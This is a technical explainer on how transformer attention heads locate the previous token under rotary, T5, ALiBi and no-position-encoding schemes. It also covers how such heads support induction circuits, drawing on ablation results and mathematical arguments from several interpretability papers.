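To find out which frequencies matter in Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues ran the model on ten quotations from Shakespeare and averaged the lengths of the query and key arrows at each frequency. In every layer, most of the length was in the slow frequencies. The fast ones stood out mainly in the first and last layers. Two heads in the first layer used them much more than the others did, and both were positional, with one attending to the current token and the other to the previous one. They report that strong use of the fastest frequencies was a remarkably consistent sign of a positional head.

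Barbero and colleagues also tested whether the previous-token head follows their construction. If a query and key lined up perfectly after rotation, their logit would equal the product of their lengths divided by √d_k. For seven tokens of one prompt, the logit for the previous token reached between 18% and 45% of that limit. Two random vectors with 256 entries would typically produce a logit within about 6% of the limit on either side of zero, so the alignment is real but far from perfect. The current-token head reached 70% to 81% on the tokens after the first. Barbero and colleagues expected the previous-token head to fall further short of the limit because it also has to learn the rotation by one step.

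Although the alignment was imperfect, the previous token's logit exceeded the current token's by between 10.6 and 30. If all the competing logits were as low as the current token's, a margin of 10.6 would be enough to give the previous token 98% of the attention among 1,000 tokens.

Arrow lengths show only how much a frequency could contribute to the logit, since two long arrows at right angles contribute nothing. Showing that a head depends on its fast frequencies requires changing them.

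### Removing frequencies

Cheng and colleagues divided the RoPE frequencies in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B into fast, medium and slow bands, then stopped RoPE from rotating six pairs spread across one band. An unrotated pair contributes the same amount at every offset, so it can no longer help the head find a position. The table shows the average attention to the previous token for the three strongest heads in each model.

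| Model | Head | Original | Without six fast | Without six medium | Without six slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Gemma-7B | L19H13 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Gemma-7B | L13H3 | 0.333 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Llama3-8B | L0H2 | 0.560 | 0.114 | 0.530 | 0.557 |
| Llama3-8B | L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Llama3-8B | L1H20 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.331 | 0.341 |
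| Qwen2.5-7B | L21H15 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L13H13 | 0.664 | 0.108 | 0.629 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L0H6 | 0.655 | 0.120 | 0.558 | 0.647 |

In seven of the nine heads, removing six fast frequencies cut attention to the previous token by 80% to 95%. Removing six medium ones cut it by at most 15%, and removing six slow ones made almost no difference. Gemma's L0H7 is probably the first-layer previous-token head that Barbero and colleagues call head 8, apparently counting from one. Removing its fast frequencies cut its attention to the previous token from 0.904 to 0.043, which provides the causal evidence missing from their measurements.

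The two exceptions, both in Gemma, dropped by the same amount whichever band lost frequencies. Removing the frequencies may have had no effect on these heads, and the drop may have come from some other difference between the original measurement and the later ones. That seems more likely than fast and slow frequencies mattering equally to three decimal places. The heads might depend on fast frequencies that were not among the six, or on information that earlier heads had moved, as GPT-2's L4H11 does.

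### Nearly identical queries and keys

The construction also requires queries and keys that hardly depend on the token. To test this, Cheng and colleagues measured the share of the total squared length of a head's queries, before rotation, that lies along a single direction. They did the same for keys. If every token had the same query, the share would be 1. In each model, the average share across the positional heads was above 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both, and the lengths of the vectors also varied little. The residual stream that these heads read from varies much more. For Qwen's L21H15, the share is 0.96 for queries and 0.71 for keys, but only 0.24 for the residual stream.

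If all the keys are identical, a token's attention depends only on the offset, because the other tokens cannot affect the logits. If all the queries are identical but the keys vary, every token prefers the same offset, though an unusual key at another offset can still attract attention. In five of the nine heads in the table, including all three in Llama, the queries are more uniform than the keys.

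A share of 0.71 still leaves room for the keys to vary, because the remaining 29% of the squared length corresponds to a component about half as long as the whole key. This variation may help explain why eight of the nine heads attend less to the previous token on real documents than on random tokens. The exception, Qwen's L0H6, has the most uniform keys, with a share of 0.999. Among the other eight, though, the drop isn't clearly smaller for heads with more uniform keys.

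Cheng and colleagues found two causes of this uniformity, but traced them only in the first layer, where the heads read token embeddings directly. In Gemma and Llama, the embeddings lie roughly on a cone, all making about the same angle with a common axis. The query and key matrices amplify the part of each embedding along this axis, which is nearly the same for every token, so the parts that distinguish tokens become relatively small. In Gemma's L0H7, 95% of the squared length of a typical token's query comes from a single direction of the query matrix.

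Qwen2.5 achieves the same result by adding learned constants, like GPT-2's query bias, to every query and key. In its first-layer positional heads, these constants are so large that they outweigh the part that depends on the token. Without them, the queries would be much less uniform. In L0H6, the largest direction accounts for only 26% of the squared length of the token-dependent part.

Bushnaq and colleagues' model also uses RoPE. In their decomposition of it, the query and key pieces behind attention to recent tokens are active on almost every token, as they would be if the queries and keys were nearly constant.

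If a head's queries hardly vary, much of its query matrix is redundant. Cheng and colleagues compressed the query and key matrices in Qwen2.5-7B wherever a few directions carried nearly all of the signal. This removed 6.5% of the parameters in those matrices and barely changed the average score on a set of long-document tasks (from 37.80 to 37.84). A similar compression of Llama3-8B removed 5.9% and lowered the score from 38.60 to 38.00. The method compressed any head that met the criterion, so these results aren't specific to positional heads.

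### Similar neighbours make even diagonals

A head can produce diagonals under a looser condition. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, assume only that each query is close to the next one and each key is close to the next one. If no step is larger than ε, they prove that

|sᵢ₊₁,ⱼ₊₁ − sᵢⱼ| ≤ Cε

for some constant C. Moving both the reading token and the attended token forward by one keeps the offset the same, so the logit hardly changes from one cell of a diagonal to the next. In a Qwen2.5 head with a strong diagonal, the similarity between successive vectors was 0.99 for queries and 0.96 for keys.

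The theorem makes weaker assumptions than Cheng and colleagues' account, because it lets queries drift a long way over a text as long as each step is small. But it also explains less. It shows why a diagonal stays even along its length, but not why one diagonal is brighter than the others, since a head that attends equally to every token also satisfies it perfectly.

Yang and colleagues present it as a way to explain diagonals without relying only on fast frequencies. In one of their examples, a head has a single diagonal, but the head's strongest pair takes about 2.4 million tokens to complete a turn. A pair that slow barely changes between neighbouring tokens, so it can't single out an offset by itself. Either weaker, faster pairs or the tokens themselves must make the diagonal stand out.

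They also edited this head's keys to move the large component to a faster pair. Parallel diagonals then appeared, spaced one full turn of the new frequency apart. By their formula, the spacing is about 10 tokens for one of the pairs they tried and 18 for another. These diagonals are the near-repetition from the worked example, which becomes visible when one frequency dominates.

### Heads that combine position and content

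A single head can use some frequencies to find a position and others to recognise a token. Barbero and colleagues found such a head in Gemma 7B. It attends to the previous token only if that token is an apostrophe. In "I'm", the token "m" attends to the apostrophe. Tokens that don't follow an apostrophe attend to the special token at the start of the text instead.

An apostrophe in the previous position has a logit of about 7, the start token about 2, and all other tokens between 0 and −12. The difference of 5 gives the apostrophe about 99% of the attention split between it and the start token. The head's keys are active in the fastest frequencies, and Barbero and colleagues take this to be how the head detects that the apostrophe is exactly one place back.

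Much of the preference for the start token comes from one slow frequency, which turns by about 0.0002 radians per token. After scaling, it adds about 1.6 to the start token's logit and subtracts about 5.3 from every other token's. The other frequencies must therefore add about 12 to an apostrophe's logit for it to reach 7. The slow frequency turns by only a quarter of a circle over 8,000 tokens, roughly the longest text Gemma 7B handles, so both contributions keep their sign. Based on the vectors that Barbero and colleagues report, the start token's contribution would become negative after about 11,000 tokens.

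A head like this would barely show up in a count of previous-token heads, because most tokens don't follow an apostrophe. When a token does follow one, the head is as precise about position as any purely positional head.

### Training without some of the rotations

In the apostrophe head, the slow frequency helps recognise a token, and its rotation serves no obvious purpose. Barbero and colleagues therefore proposed p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the pairs. They trained versions of the smaller Gemma 2B from scratch on texts of 8,192 tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

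| Pairs that rotate | Wikipedia | FlanV2 (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| All, standard RoPE | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All, with slower low frequencies | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Fastest 75% | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest 75% | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Fastest 25% | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Leaving the slowest quarter unrotated gave the best score on both datasets, although the improvement on FlanV2 was less than 0.001. This supports the idea that models don't need those rotations. On Wikipedia, rotating only the fastest quarter closed 83% of the gap between no rotation and standard RoPE.

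The fourth row is harder to reconcile with the importance of fast frequencies. Leaving the fastest quarter unrotated removes every frequency above about 0.1 radians per token, yet the model did slightly better than standard RoPE on Wikipedia and only slightly worse on FlanV2. A wave of 0.1 radians per token puts the previous token's score 0.005λ above its neighbours', about a ninetieth of the lead the fastest wave provides. Building a sharp peak from such waves would take implausibly long vectors.

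The model might have managed without sharp previous-token heads, or it might have built them differently. For example, it could have used a rising slope instead of a peak, as GPT-2's L2H2 does. With a wave that turns 0.1 radians per token, a slope can separate neighbouring tokens by about 0.1λ, some 20 times more than a peak can. Nobody appears to have examined the heads in this version of Gemma, so these explanations are speculative. Still, the result suggests that although trained models with standard RoPE depend on fast frequencies to find the previous token, a model that never had them may predict text almost as well.

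### Does the method fail on long texts?

Urrutia and colleagues argue that positional heads cope less well with longer inputs than heads that match symbols. In their number task, the current token sets how many places to look back. They prove that a head with one frequency can solve this task by using identical keys and rotating the query back one step for "1", two steps for "2", and so on. This is the same construction as for a previous-token head, but with a variable offset. In a model they trained, the queries and keys formed a similar arrangement at the frequency that mattered most.

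The weakness of this head is that its wave eventually almost repeats. Suppose the text has n tokens, and divide the circle into n equal arcs. The wave passes through n + 1 angles in n steps, so at least two of them must fall in the same arc. The number of steps between those two brings the wave back to within 2π/n radians of where it started. With a strength of 1, the gap between the highest logit and the runner-up is therefore at most

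2π² / n²

At 17 tokens, the length used in training, the limit is 0.07. At 100 tokens it is 0.002.

In the letter task, each token is a pair of symbols, and the model must find an earlier pair whose first letter matches the second letter of the current one. A head can do this with a very slow frequency or no rotation, so its margin need not shrink in the same way. The trained models behaved as predicted. When Urrutia and colleagues added irrelevant tokens at the start of the text, accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens, about 50 times the training length. The model for the number task barely generalized to longer texts.

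They did not test a head with a fixed offset of 1. The limit on the gap doesn't depend on the offset, so it would also apply to a previous-token head with a single frequency. But real heads use several frequencies, and a near-tie requires all of them to return close to their peaks at the same offset. If the argument is extended to m frequencies of equal strength, the score at some other offset must come within 2π²/n^(2/m) of the peak, per frequency. For n = 4,096, that is about a millionth for one frequency and 0.31 for four. For ten it is 3.7, which imposes no limit because the gap can't exceed 2.

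Near-ties do occur in real models within these lengths. In *WavePrune*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) averaged the attention of L0H20, a previous-token head in Qwen3-8B, over 100 texts of 4,096 tokens. Attention was concentrated at offset 1, but a considerable part went to fainter diagonals further back, which they call ghosts. They also prove that if all queries are identical and all keys are identical, infinitely many offsets have logits arbitrarily close to the highest, however many frequencies there are. The theorem doesn't determine how far back those offsets are. Qwen3-8B may be prone to nearby ghosts because its frequencies are more widely spaced than Gemma's, with only four above half a radian per token.

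WavePrune removed the ghosts from L0H20 by ignoring each frequency's contribution once the offset exceeds one full turn. The fastest wave then counts only for the last six tokens and can no longer favour offset 45. WavePrune also raised Qwen3-8B's average score on long-text tasks from 35.7 to 40.0 and improved the scores of three of the four other models tested, but Llama3.1-8B's score fell from 38.2 to 35.2. Those tasks also depend on heads that search the text by content, so we can't tell from the scores how much the previous-token heads contributed.

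In a more direct test, Du and colleagues trained small models to predict a sequence in which each number is the last three digits of the sum of the previous four. They trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and tested on sequences of 4,096. At the longer length, the standard model kept 76.7% of its attention to nearby tokens, and the model with WavePrune kept 82.8%. The ghosts therefore account for some of the lost attention. The rest may come from having more tokens to attend to.

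An idealised head shows how slowly this can happen at offset 1. It has ten frequencies, equal to Gemma's ten fastest, each with a strength of 2, so its peak is 20. Logits for distant tokens swing above and below zero, but the softmax gives more weight to the high ones, so they have about the same effect as if they were all 8.2. The effective margin is therefore 11.8. The previous token would get about 98% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens and about 56% in one of 100,000.

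Length therefore affects offset 1, but much less than results on the number task suggest. Gemma's L0H7 still gives the previous token 90% of its attention on documents of 6,000 tokens. Urrutia and colleagues gave a one-step version of the number task to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, all without step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy was already below 50% at 32 tokens and below 10% at 100. On the letter task, accuracy was above 88% at 32 tokens and above 65% at 100. These texts are far too short for dilution or ghosts to disable a good previous-token head, so the models more likely struggle to turn a number into an offset, which a previous-token head never has to do.

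## Can a head find the previous token without rotary or absolute encodings?

With rotary or absolute encodings, a head can find the previous token by lining up waves at offset 1. T5 and ALiBi instead add to each attention logit a number that depends on the offset. The previous token is easy to find with T5's learned numbers and harder to find with ALiBi's fixed ones. In models with no position encoding, a single head can't find it reliably, although several layers together might.

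### T5's learned biases

In T5, the logit is the dot product of the query and key plus a learned bias for the offset:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ + b(i − j)

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule T5 uses to assign biases to offsets. The original T5 has 32 biases per head. Each offset from 0 to 15 has its own bias, and larger offsets share biases in groups that widen with distance. By the paper's formula, all offsets of 113 or more share a single bias.

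Since offset 1 has its own bias, training can raise it. Suppose b(1) is 10, every other bias is 0, and the dot products are all equal. The previous token then gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 tokens and 69% among 10,000. Lowering the last bias to −10 raises the 69% to 99.5%, because the 9,887 most distant tokens then get almost no attention. The biases aren't periodic, so they don't create false peaks further back, and repeated tokens don't disrupt the head as they do GPT-2's L2H2. The head only needs dot products that vary little compared with the bias.

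### ALiBi's fixed penalty

ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows steadily with distance:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ − m(i − j)

The slope m is fixed before training and differs between heads. In a model with eight heads per layer, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. The penalty is zero for the current token and m for the previous one, so it always favors the current token. To attend mainly to the previous token, the head has to suppress the current token by some other means. It could lower the logit of any token that matches the current one, as L2H2 does.

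The next table shows the result for the steepest of the eight slopes in a long text, assuming that matching the current token lowers the logit by 5 and that the dot products are otherwise equal.

| Effects included | Current token | Previous token | Two back | Further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi penalty only | 39% | 24% | 14% | 22% |
| With suppression of matching tokens | 0.4% | 39% | 24% | 37% |
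| The same, but the previous token is identical to the current one | 0.7% | 0.4% | 39% | 60% |

Stronger suppression would barely help, because the previous token's attention score is only 0.5 higher than that of the token before it. Even if the current token got no attention, the previous token's share would be 1 − exp(−m), where m is the slope. This is 39% for a slope of 1/2, 22% for 1/4 and 0.4% for 1/256. ALiBi's slopes are always below 1, so the share can't exceed 63% in a model of any size. A first-layer head can't avoid this limit, because its keys identify tokens but not their positions. A later head could, if earlier layers had already added information about each token's neighbours, as happens before GPT-2's L4H11.

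Two broad ALiBi heads in successive layers can also together favour the previous token, even if neither suppresses the current one. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) calculates how much each token contributes after several layers of attention. Information from a token d places back can reach the current position through two layers by d + 1 routes, since the first layer can cover any part of the distance. That token's contribution is therefore proportional to (d + 1)exp(−md), where m is the ALiBi slope. With a slope of 1/2, the current token contributes 15%, the previous token 19% and the one before that 17%. This peak is very weak, and the calculation ignores the residual stream's direct path, which would add to the current token's share.

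Kazemnejad and colleagues measured where small decoders, each with 12 layers of 12 heads, attended after being trained to add numbers while writing out the steps. The ALiBi model attended mostly to nearby tokens, while the T5-style model attended to both nearby and distant ones. These results are averaged over all heads and layers, and distance is measured as a fraction of the text's length, so they can't show whether any head attended most to the previous token. Testing this would require measuring each head's average attention weight on the previous token, in T5 itself or in an ALiBi model such as BLOOM.

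ALiBi's limit on sharp first-layer heads doesn't seem to make models worse at predicting text. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained decoders with 1.3 billion parameters on the same data with different encodings. ALiBi had the best perplexity, at 12.51, followed by sinusoidal encodings at 12.93 and learned embeddings at 13.05. The model with no encoding was close behind, at 13.10.

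### What one head can't do without an encoding

In a model with no position encoding (NoPE), a first-layer head gives a token the same logit wherever it appears. Barbero and colleagues use this to prove that a NoPE head can't be a previous-token head. Their example is a start token followed by the same token twice. At the third position, the head should attend to the second, but the second and third positions have the same key, so each gets less than half of the attention, however large the vectors are.

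The limit falls as a token recurs. If the previous token appears 50 times in the available text, a first-layer head can give the latest occurrence at most 2% of its attention.

Even when no token repeats, a first-layer NoPE head can't reliably find the previous token. Suppose "slept" follows four different tokens, and a first-layer head at "slept" gives "ley" 90% of its attention. It will give "ley" the same 90% wherever "ley" appears among the four. Averaged over all the possible orders, the previous token gets at most a quarter of the attention. With 1,000 different tokens before the current one, it gets at most 0.1%. In Urrutia and colleagues' terms, the head is purely symbolic.

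Barbero and colleagues limit their claim to a head on its own. The claim matters in practice because Gemma 7B has a previous-token head in its first layer, which a NoPE model could not have. The proof doesn't rule out such heads in later layers, where the keys also depend on the outputs of earlier layers.

### When later layers can tell copies apart

In Barbero and colleagues' example, one layer of attention is enough to distinguish two copies of the same token. Suppose a first-layer head spreads its attention evenly. Its output is an average of one start token and one ordinary token at the second position, and of one start token and two ordinary tokens at the third. The two copies therefore have different vectors after the first layer, so their keys in the second layer can differ.

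If the text is one repeated token with no start token, a model without positional encodings has identical vectors at every position, however many layers it has. Attention takes a weighted average of the values, and the average of identical vectors is the same vector, whatever the weights. The feed-forward block applies the same function at every position, so all positions enter the second layer identical, and the argument repeats for every layer after that. At position n, every head therefore gives each of the first n tokens exactly 1/n of its attention and can't single out the previous one.

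Varied text makes positions distinguishable, but only from the first different token onwards. In a text that starts "b b b a", the first three positions have identical representations in every layer, because the causal mask prevents them from attending to "a". In "a b b", the two copies of "b" become distinguishable after one layer, just as they do after a start token.

Kazemnejad and colleagues show how a NoPE decoder could go further and calculate exact positions. A first-layer head attends evenly to all available tokens and copies a 1 from the start token and a 0 from every other token. Its output at position t is therefore 1/t, which the feed-forward block converts to t. A head in the next layer can then use (1, −t) as part of its query and (i, 1) as part of its key. Their dot product is

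i − t = −(t − i)

This is the same as an ALiBi penalty with a slope of 1, so it favours the current token. But the feed-forward block can also write other functions of position, which makes a peak at offset 1 possible. If it writes i² as well as i, the second-layer head can compute

2λ(t − 1)i − λi² = λ(t − 1)² − λ(i − (t − 1))²

The first term on the right is the same for every attended token, so it doesn't affect the softmax. The second term is highest at i = t − 1, the previous token, and is λ lower at the positions on either side. With λ = 5, the previous token gets about 99% of the attention at any text length. So in principle, a NoPE decoder can have a sharp previous-token head in its second layer.

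In practice, this would be hard in long texts. The first head's output differs by 0.011 between positions 9 and 10, but by only 0.000001 between positions 999 and 1,000. The feed-forward block would have to turn that difference into a full step of 1. At position 1,000, the two terms on the left would also be in the millions, while the logits of neighbouring tokens would differ by only 5. Kazemnejad and colleagues rely on a general theorem that a wide enough feed-forward block can approximate any such function. Barbero and colleagues consider this reliance a practical limitation.

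Wu and colleagues tested whether networks learn anything like this. Each text contained eight labelled items, followed by a query that matched either the first or the last item, with equal probability. Two-layer networks with sinusoidal or rotary encodings learned to favour both ends. A network with only the causal mask learned to favour the first item but not the last. Wu and colleagues conclude that the mask only favours early tokens and doesn't imitate a position encoding.

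That conclusion is too broad, because the experiment lacked two things the construction requires: a feed-forward block between the attention layers to convert 1/t into a position, and a start token at the beginning of each text. The experiment does show that two layers of attention with a causal mask don't easily learn to favour recent tokens, even when the task rewards it.

### What trained NoPE decoders know about order

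For each layer of their 24-layer NoPE model, Haviv and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to predict a token's position from its vector in the residual stream. The probes did no better than chance at the input, but were clearly better than chance within four layers. By the middle of the network, they were about as accurate as probes on the model with learned embeddings.

They also shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen point and measured how well a NoPE model predicted the next token. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11, so the model's predictions depend heavily on order. The position information appears to come from the causal mask, because an encoder, which has no causal mask, failed to learn without position encodings. Its perplexity was 147, compared with about 4 for encoders that had them.

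A previous-token head must distinguish adjacent positions throughout the text, so knowing a token's approximate position isn't enough. The probe's position estimates became less precise further into the text. The ALiBi model also seemed to contain less information about absolute position than the NoPE model, yet it predicted text better. The probe therefore may not measure the information a previous-token head needs.

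Kazemnejad and colleagues directly compared attention patterns in models with different positional encodings. They trained the models to translate commands such as "jump twice and run left" into sequences of actions. To compare two models, they found the most similar pair of heads in each layer, taking one head from each model. The NoPE model's attention patterns were most like those of the model with T5's biases and least like those of the models with sinusoidal and rotary encodings.

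T5's biases can produce a sharp peak at offset 1, but the similarity doesn't show that either model had one. The comparison uses only the most similar pair of heads in each layer, which could both spread their attention broadly. In the addition experiment, the NoPE model also resembled the T5-style model, attending to both nearby and distant tokens, but this was again an average over all heads.

Larger NoPE models also contain sharp heads. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, trained a NoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters and 704 heads. Its average score on seven commonsense reasoning tests was 46.2%, against 46.1% for a rotary model. Some heads had an attention entropy of about 1, as they would if they divided their attention evenly between two or three tokens. Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens those are, so the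 heads could be attending to the previous token, to a sink or to words with a particular meaning.

Removing the encoding also doesn't prevent attention from spreading out in long texts. The model was trained on 2,048 tokens, and its predictions began to deteriorate at about 2,400, just as its attention began to spread out. Multiplying every attention logit by 1.2 extended its range to 4,096 tokens. Doubling the length of the text raises the logit margin a head needs by ln 2, or about 0.69. A factor of 1.2 would add that much to a margin of about 3.5.

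### Similar neighbours

If NoPE models don't calculate exact positions, they could still use a simpler signal. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose that nearby tokens have similar vectors because they have averaged over nearly the same earlier tokens. The average at position 5 includes everything in the average at position 4, plus one more token. If attention is even and the values are unrelated, the cosine similarity between positions i and j, with j the earlier one, is

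√(j / i)

From position 5, the similarity is 0.89 at offset 1 and 0.77 at offset 2.

To test this, Zuo and colleagues trained six-layer NoPE models on four tasks, such as addition and reversing a string of digits. They measured how often the closer of two earlier positions had a vector more similar to the current position's. At the input, this happened about half the time, as expected by chance. After one layer, it happened 97% to 99% of the time in untrained models and 80% to 95% in trained ones. The pattern therefore comes from the mask and doesn't depend on training. In the last layers of the trained models, the rate fell to between 76% and 85%, still above chance.

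An earlier hypothesis was that position is stored in the variance of the vectors, which shrinks as they average over more tokens. In Zuo and colleagues' trained models, variance was a less reliable guide to order than similarity, and in one example the order had reversed by the last layer.

The texts in these experiments had only about 9 to 22 tokens, and the signal fades quickly with length. At position 1,000, the similarity is 0.9995 at offset 1 and 0.9990 at offset 2. A head would have to multiply that difference by about 2,200 to give the previous token a lead of 1.1 over the one before it, roughly the lead that L2H2 has in GPT-2. At position 5, a factor of 9 would be enough. A head that favoured similar vectors would attend most to the current token, since every vector is most similar to itself, so, like an ALiBi head, it would need a separate way to suppress that token.

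### Mixing local and NoPE layers

Recent models avoid the loss of resolution by combining NoPE layers with local layers. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in these hybrids from rotary encoding to NoPE in the global layers, most recently in Kimi K3. The local layers often use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the last w tokens, including itself.

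Dawes and colleagues start from the same averaging argument, but with a window of fixed size. If attention is even within a window of 64 tokens, the outputs at neighbouring positions share 63 of their 64 terms. The similarity between outputs d positions apart is 1 − d/w, where w is the window size, and it reaches zero once the windows no longer overlap. After the first window, the similarity doesn't depend on position in the text. The last column below shows how much a head would have to multiply the similarity by to give the previous token a lead of 1.1 over the one before it.

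| Attention being averaged | Similarity at offset 1 | Similarity at offset 2 | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier tokens, at position 5 | 0.894 | 0.775 | 9 |
| All earlier tokens, at position 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 2,200 |
| Window of 64 tokens | 0.984 | 0.969 | 70 |
| Window of 128 tokens | 0.992 | 0.984 | 141 |

This signal passes through several other operations before a global layer can use it. Adding the local layer's output to the residual stream weakens the signal, because the stream also contains everything written earlier. Feed-forward blocks weaken it too, while normalisation tends to strengthen it. The global head's query and key matrices must then turn similarity into higher logits. Random matrices don't do this on average, so Dawes and colleagues predicted that the preference for nearby tokens would be in the residual stream from the start but would appear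 in the global logits only after training.

They trained hybrids with 120 million and 350 million parameters on sequences of 8,192 tokens, alternating local and global layers and varying the local window from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The results matched the prediction. Nearby positions had more similar vectors even before training, and the effect grew with training and depth. The global logits depended only weakly on distance at first, but quickly became higher for nearby tokens. The same pattern appeared on random tokens, though less consistently in the logits, so it isn't just a result of related words occurring close together.

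Smaller windows generally produced a stronger signal in the residual stream and a lower loss. Most of the models used rotary encoding inside the local layers, which could itself have created a preference for nearby tokens, so Dawes and colleagues also trained models with no encoding anywhere. Window size mattered more in these models, and those with large windows failed to learn language properly. This fits the idea that such models need a clear local signal, but changing the window also changes what else the model can do, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of position.

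The mechanism also works when the local layers use KDA, a form of linear attention that keeps a running summary of earlier tokens instead of a window. In a simplified version, each step multiplies older contributions by a factor λ below 1, so the similarity at offset d is λᵈ. If λ is 0.9, the similarity is 0.90 at offset 1 and 0.81 at offset 2. In trained KDA hybrids, the NoPE layers also attended more to nearby tokens.

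Dawes and colleagues measured logits, not attention weights, and mostly averaged them across heads, so they didn't show that any head in the global layers attends mainly to the previous token. Their measurements also begin at offset 1, so they can't show whether the previous token gets a higher logit than the current one. A hybrid may not need such a head in its global layers. If its local layers use rotary encoding, they can form previous-token heads in the usual way, because the previous token is always inside the window.

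None of these studies of NoPE and hybrid models identifies a sharp previous-token head. They provide evidence of general information about token order or a preference for nearby tokens, though sharper positional attention is possible in theory after the first layer. Haviv and colleagues have released their NoPE models, so other researchers could look for previous-token heads by measuring each head's average attention to the previous token.

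## How do previous-token heads make induction possible?

An induction head continues patterns of the form [A][B] … [A] → [B]. In "Mr Dursley slept. Mrs Durs", A is "urs" and B is "ley", so the head makes "ley" more likely as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the model's score for that token as the next one (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict the next one from pairs it learned in training and has to use the earlier part of the sequence.

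### Two heads in sequence

In the Dursley example, the standard mechanism has three steps.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "ley" attends to "urs" and adds a copy of it to the residual stream at "ley". The copy has its own subspace, so it works as a label meaning "the previous token was urs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "urs". Its key at "ley" comes from the label and not from "ley" itself, so the query and key match.
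3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the identity of "ley", which makes "ley" a likely next token.

The previous-token head labels every token this way, whether or not the text later repeats itself. One token earlier, at the second "D", the induction head would have attended to the first "urs", whose label is "D". The model can therefore copy a long name or a whole sentence one token at a time.

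This is an example of K-composition, in which an earlier head's output feeds the keys of a later head. To see it in the formulas, leave out normalisation and position, and write eⱼ for the embedding of the token at position j. If the previous-token head puts all its attention on the previous token, the stream at position j holds eⱼ + eⱼ₋₁W_OV. The induction head's logit is then

sᵢⱼ√d_k = eᵢW_QK eⱼᵀ + eᵢ(W_QK W_OVᵀ)eⱼ₋₁ᵀ

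where W_QK belongs to the induction head and W_OV to the previous-token head. The left-hand term compares the current token with the attended token. The right-hand term compares the current token with the one before the attended token. Induction needs only the right-hand term, which should be high when those two tokens are the same.

Researchers can therefore look for the circuit in the weights alone. Together with the embeddings, the matrix in the right-hand term scores every pair of tokens. The sum of the scores for identical pairs across the vocabulary measures how strongly a head favours matches. Olsson and colleagues calculated this sum for each head, weighting every earlier head by its average attention to the previous token. In their small models, the result correlated well with prefix matching.

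Real previous-token heads put some of their attention on other tokens, which weakens the label. Suppose a match adds 10 to the induction head's attention logit when the label is at full strength. Among 1,000 tokens with otherwise equal logits, "ley" then gets 96% of the induction head's attention. If the previous-token head puts only 60% of its attention on "urs", the match adds only 6 and "ley" gets 29%.

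Larger weights in the induction head can restore the margin to 10, but they also amplify stray labels. If the previous-token head gives 20% of its attention to the token two places back, "slept" also carries an "urs" label, a third as strong as the one at "ley". The larger weights then raise the attention score of "slept" by 3.3 and that of "ley" by 10, so "ley" still gets nearly 800 times as much attention. The induction head can therefore attend almost entirely to the right token even when the previous-token head gives some of its attention to other tokens.

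### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, a head's logit depends only on the two tokens involved and their positions. An induction head needs a logit that also depends on a third token, the one before the attended token. Compare two texts that end with the same token:

- A B C D … A
- C B A D … A

An induction head should attend to the token that followed the earlier A, which is B in the upper text and D in the lower one. But a first-layer head at the final A gives B the same logit in both texts, because B, the final A and their positions are unchanged. The same is true of D. The ratio of the head's attention to B to its attention to D is therefore the same in both texts, so no choice of weights or position encoding can make it favour the right token in both.

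The argument rules out an induction head in the first layer, but not every one-layer solution. In a very short text, separate heads could pass each earlier token to the feed-forward block, which could then make the comparison. The one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained never formed induction heads, and they don't seem to have learned a good substitute. In deeper models, the loss (the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) was about 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The drop was much smaller in one-layer models.

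Two layers can also produce induction without a previous-token head. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of what they call pointer arithmetic. At the second "urs", an earlier head attends to the first "urs" and copies its position instead of its identity. The induction head rotates that position forward by one token to form its query, and so attends to "ley". The same rotation in the opposite direction can produce a previous-token head from absolute embeddings. Pointer arithmetic needs position information in the residual stream, which rotary encoding doesn't put there.

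### Building the previous token into the keys

If one layer fails only because its keys lack the previous token, then supplying that token should be enough. Olsson and colleagues tested this with "smeared keys", which mix each token's key with the key before it:

k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Each head has one trained parameter α, which the function σ converts to a number between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is close to 0, the key at "ley" is almost the same as the original key of "urs", so a query that matches "urs" makes the head attend to "ley". The value vectors do not change, so the head still copies "ley".

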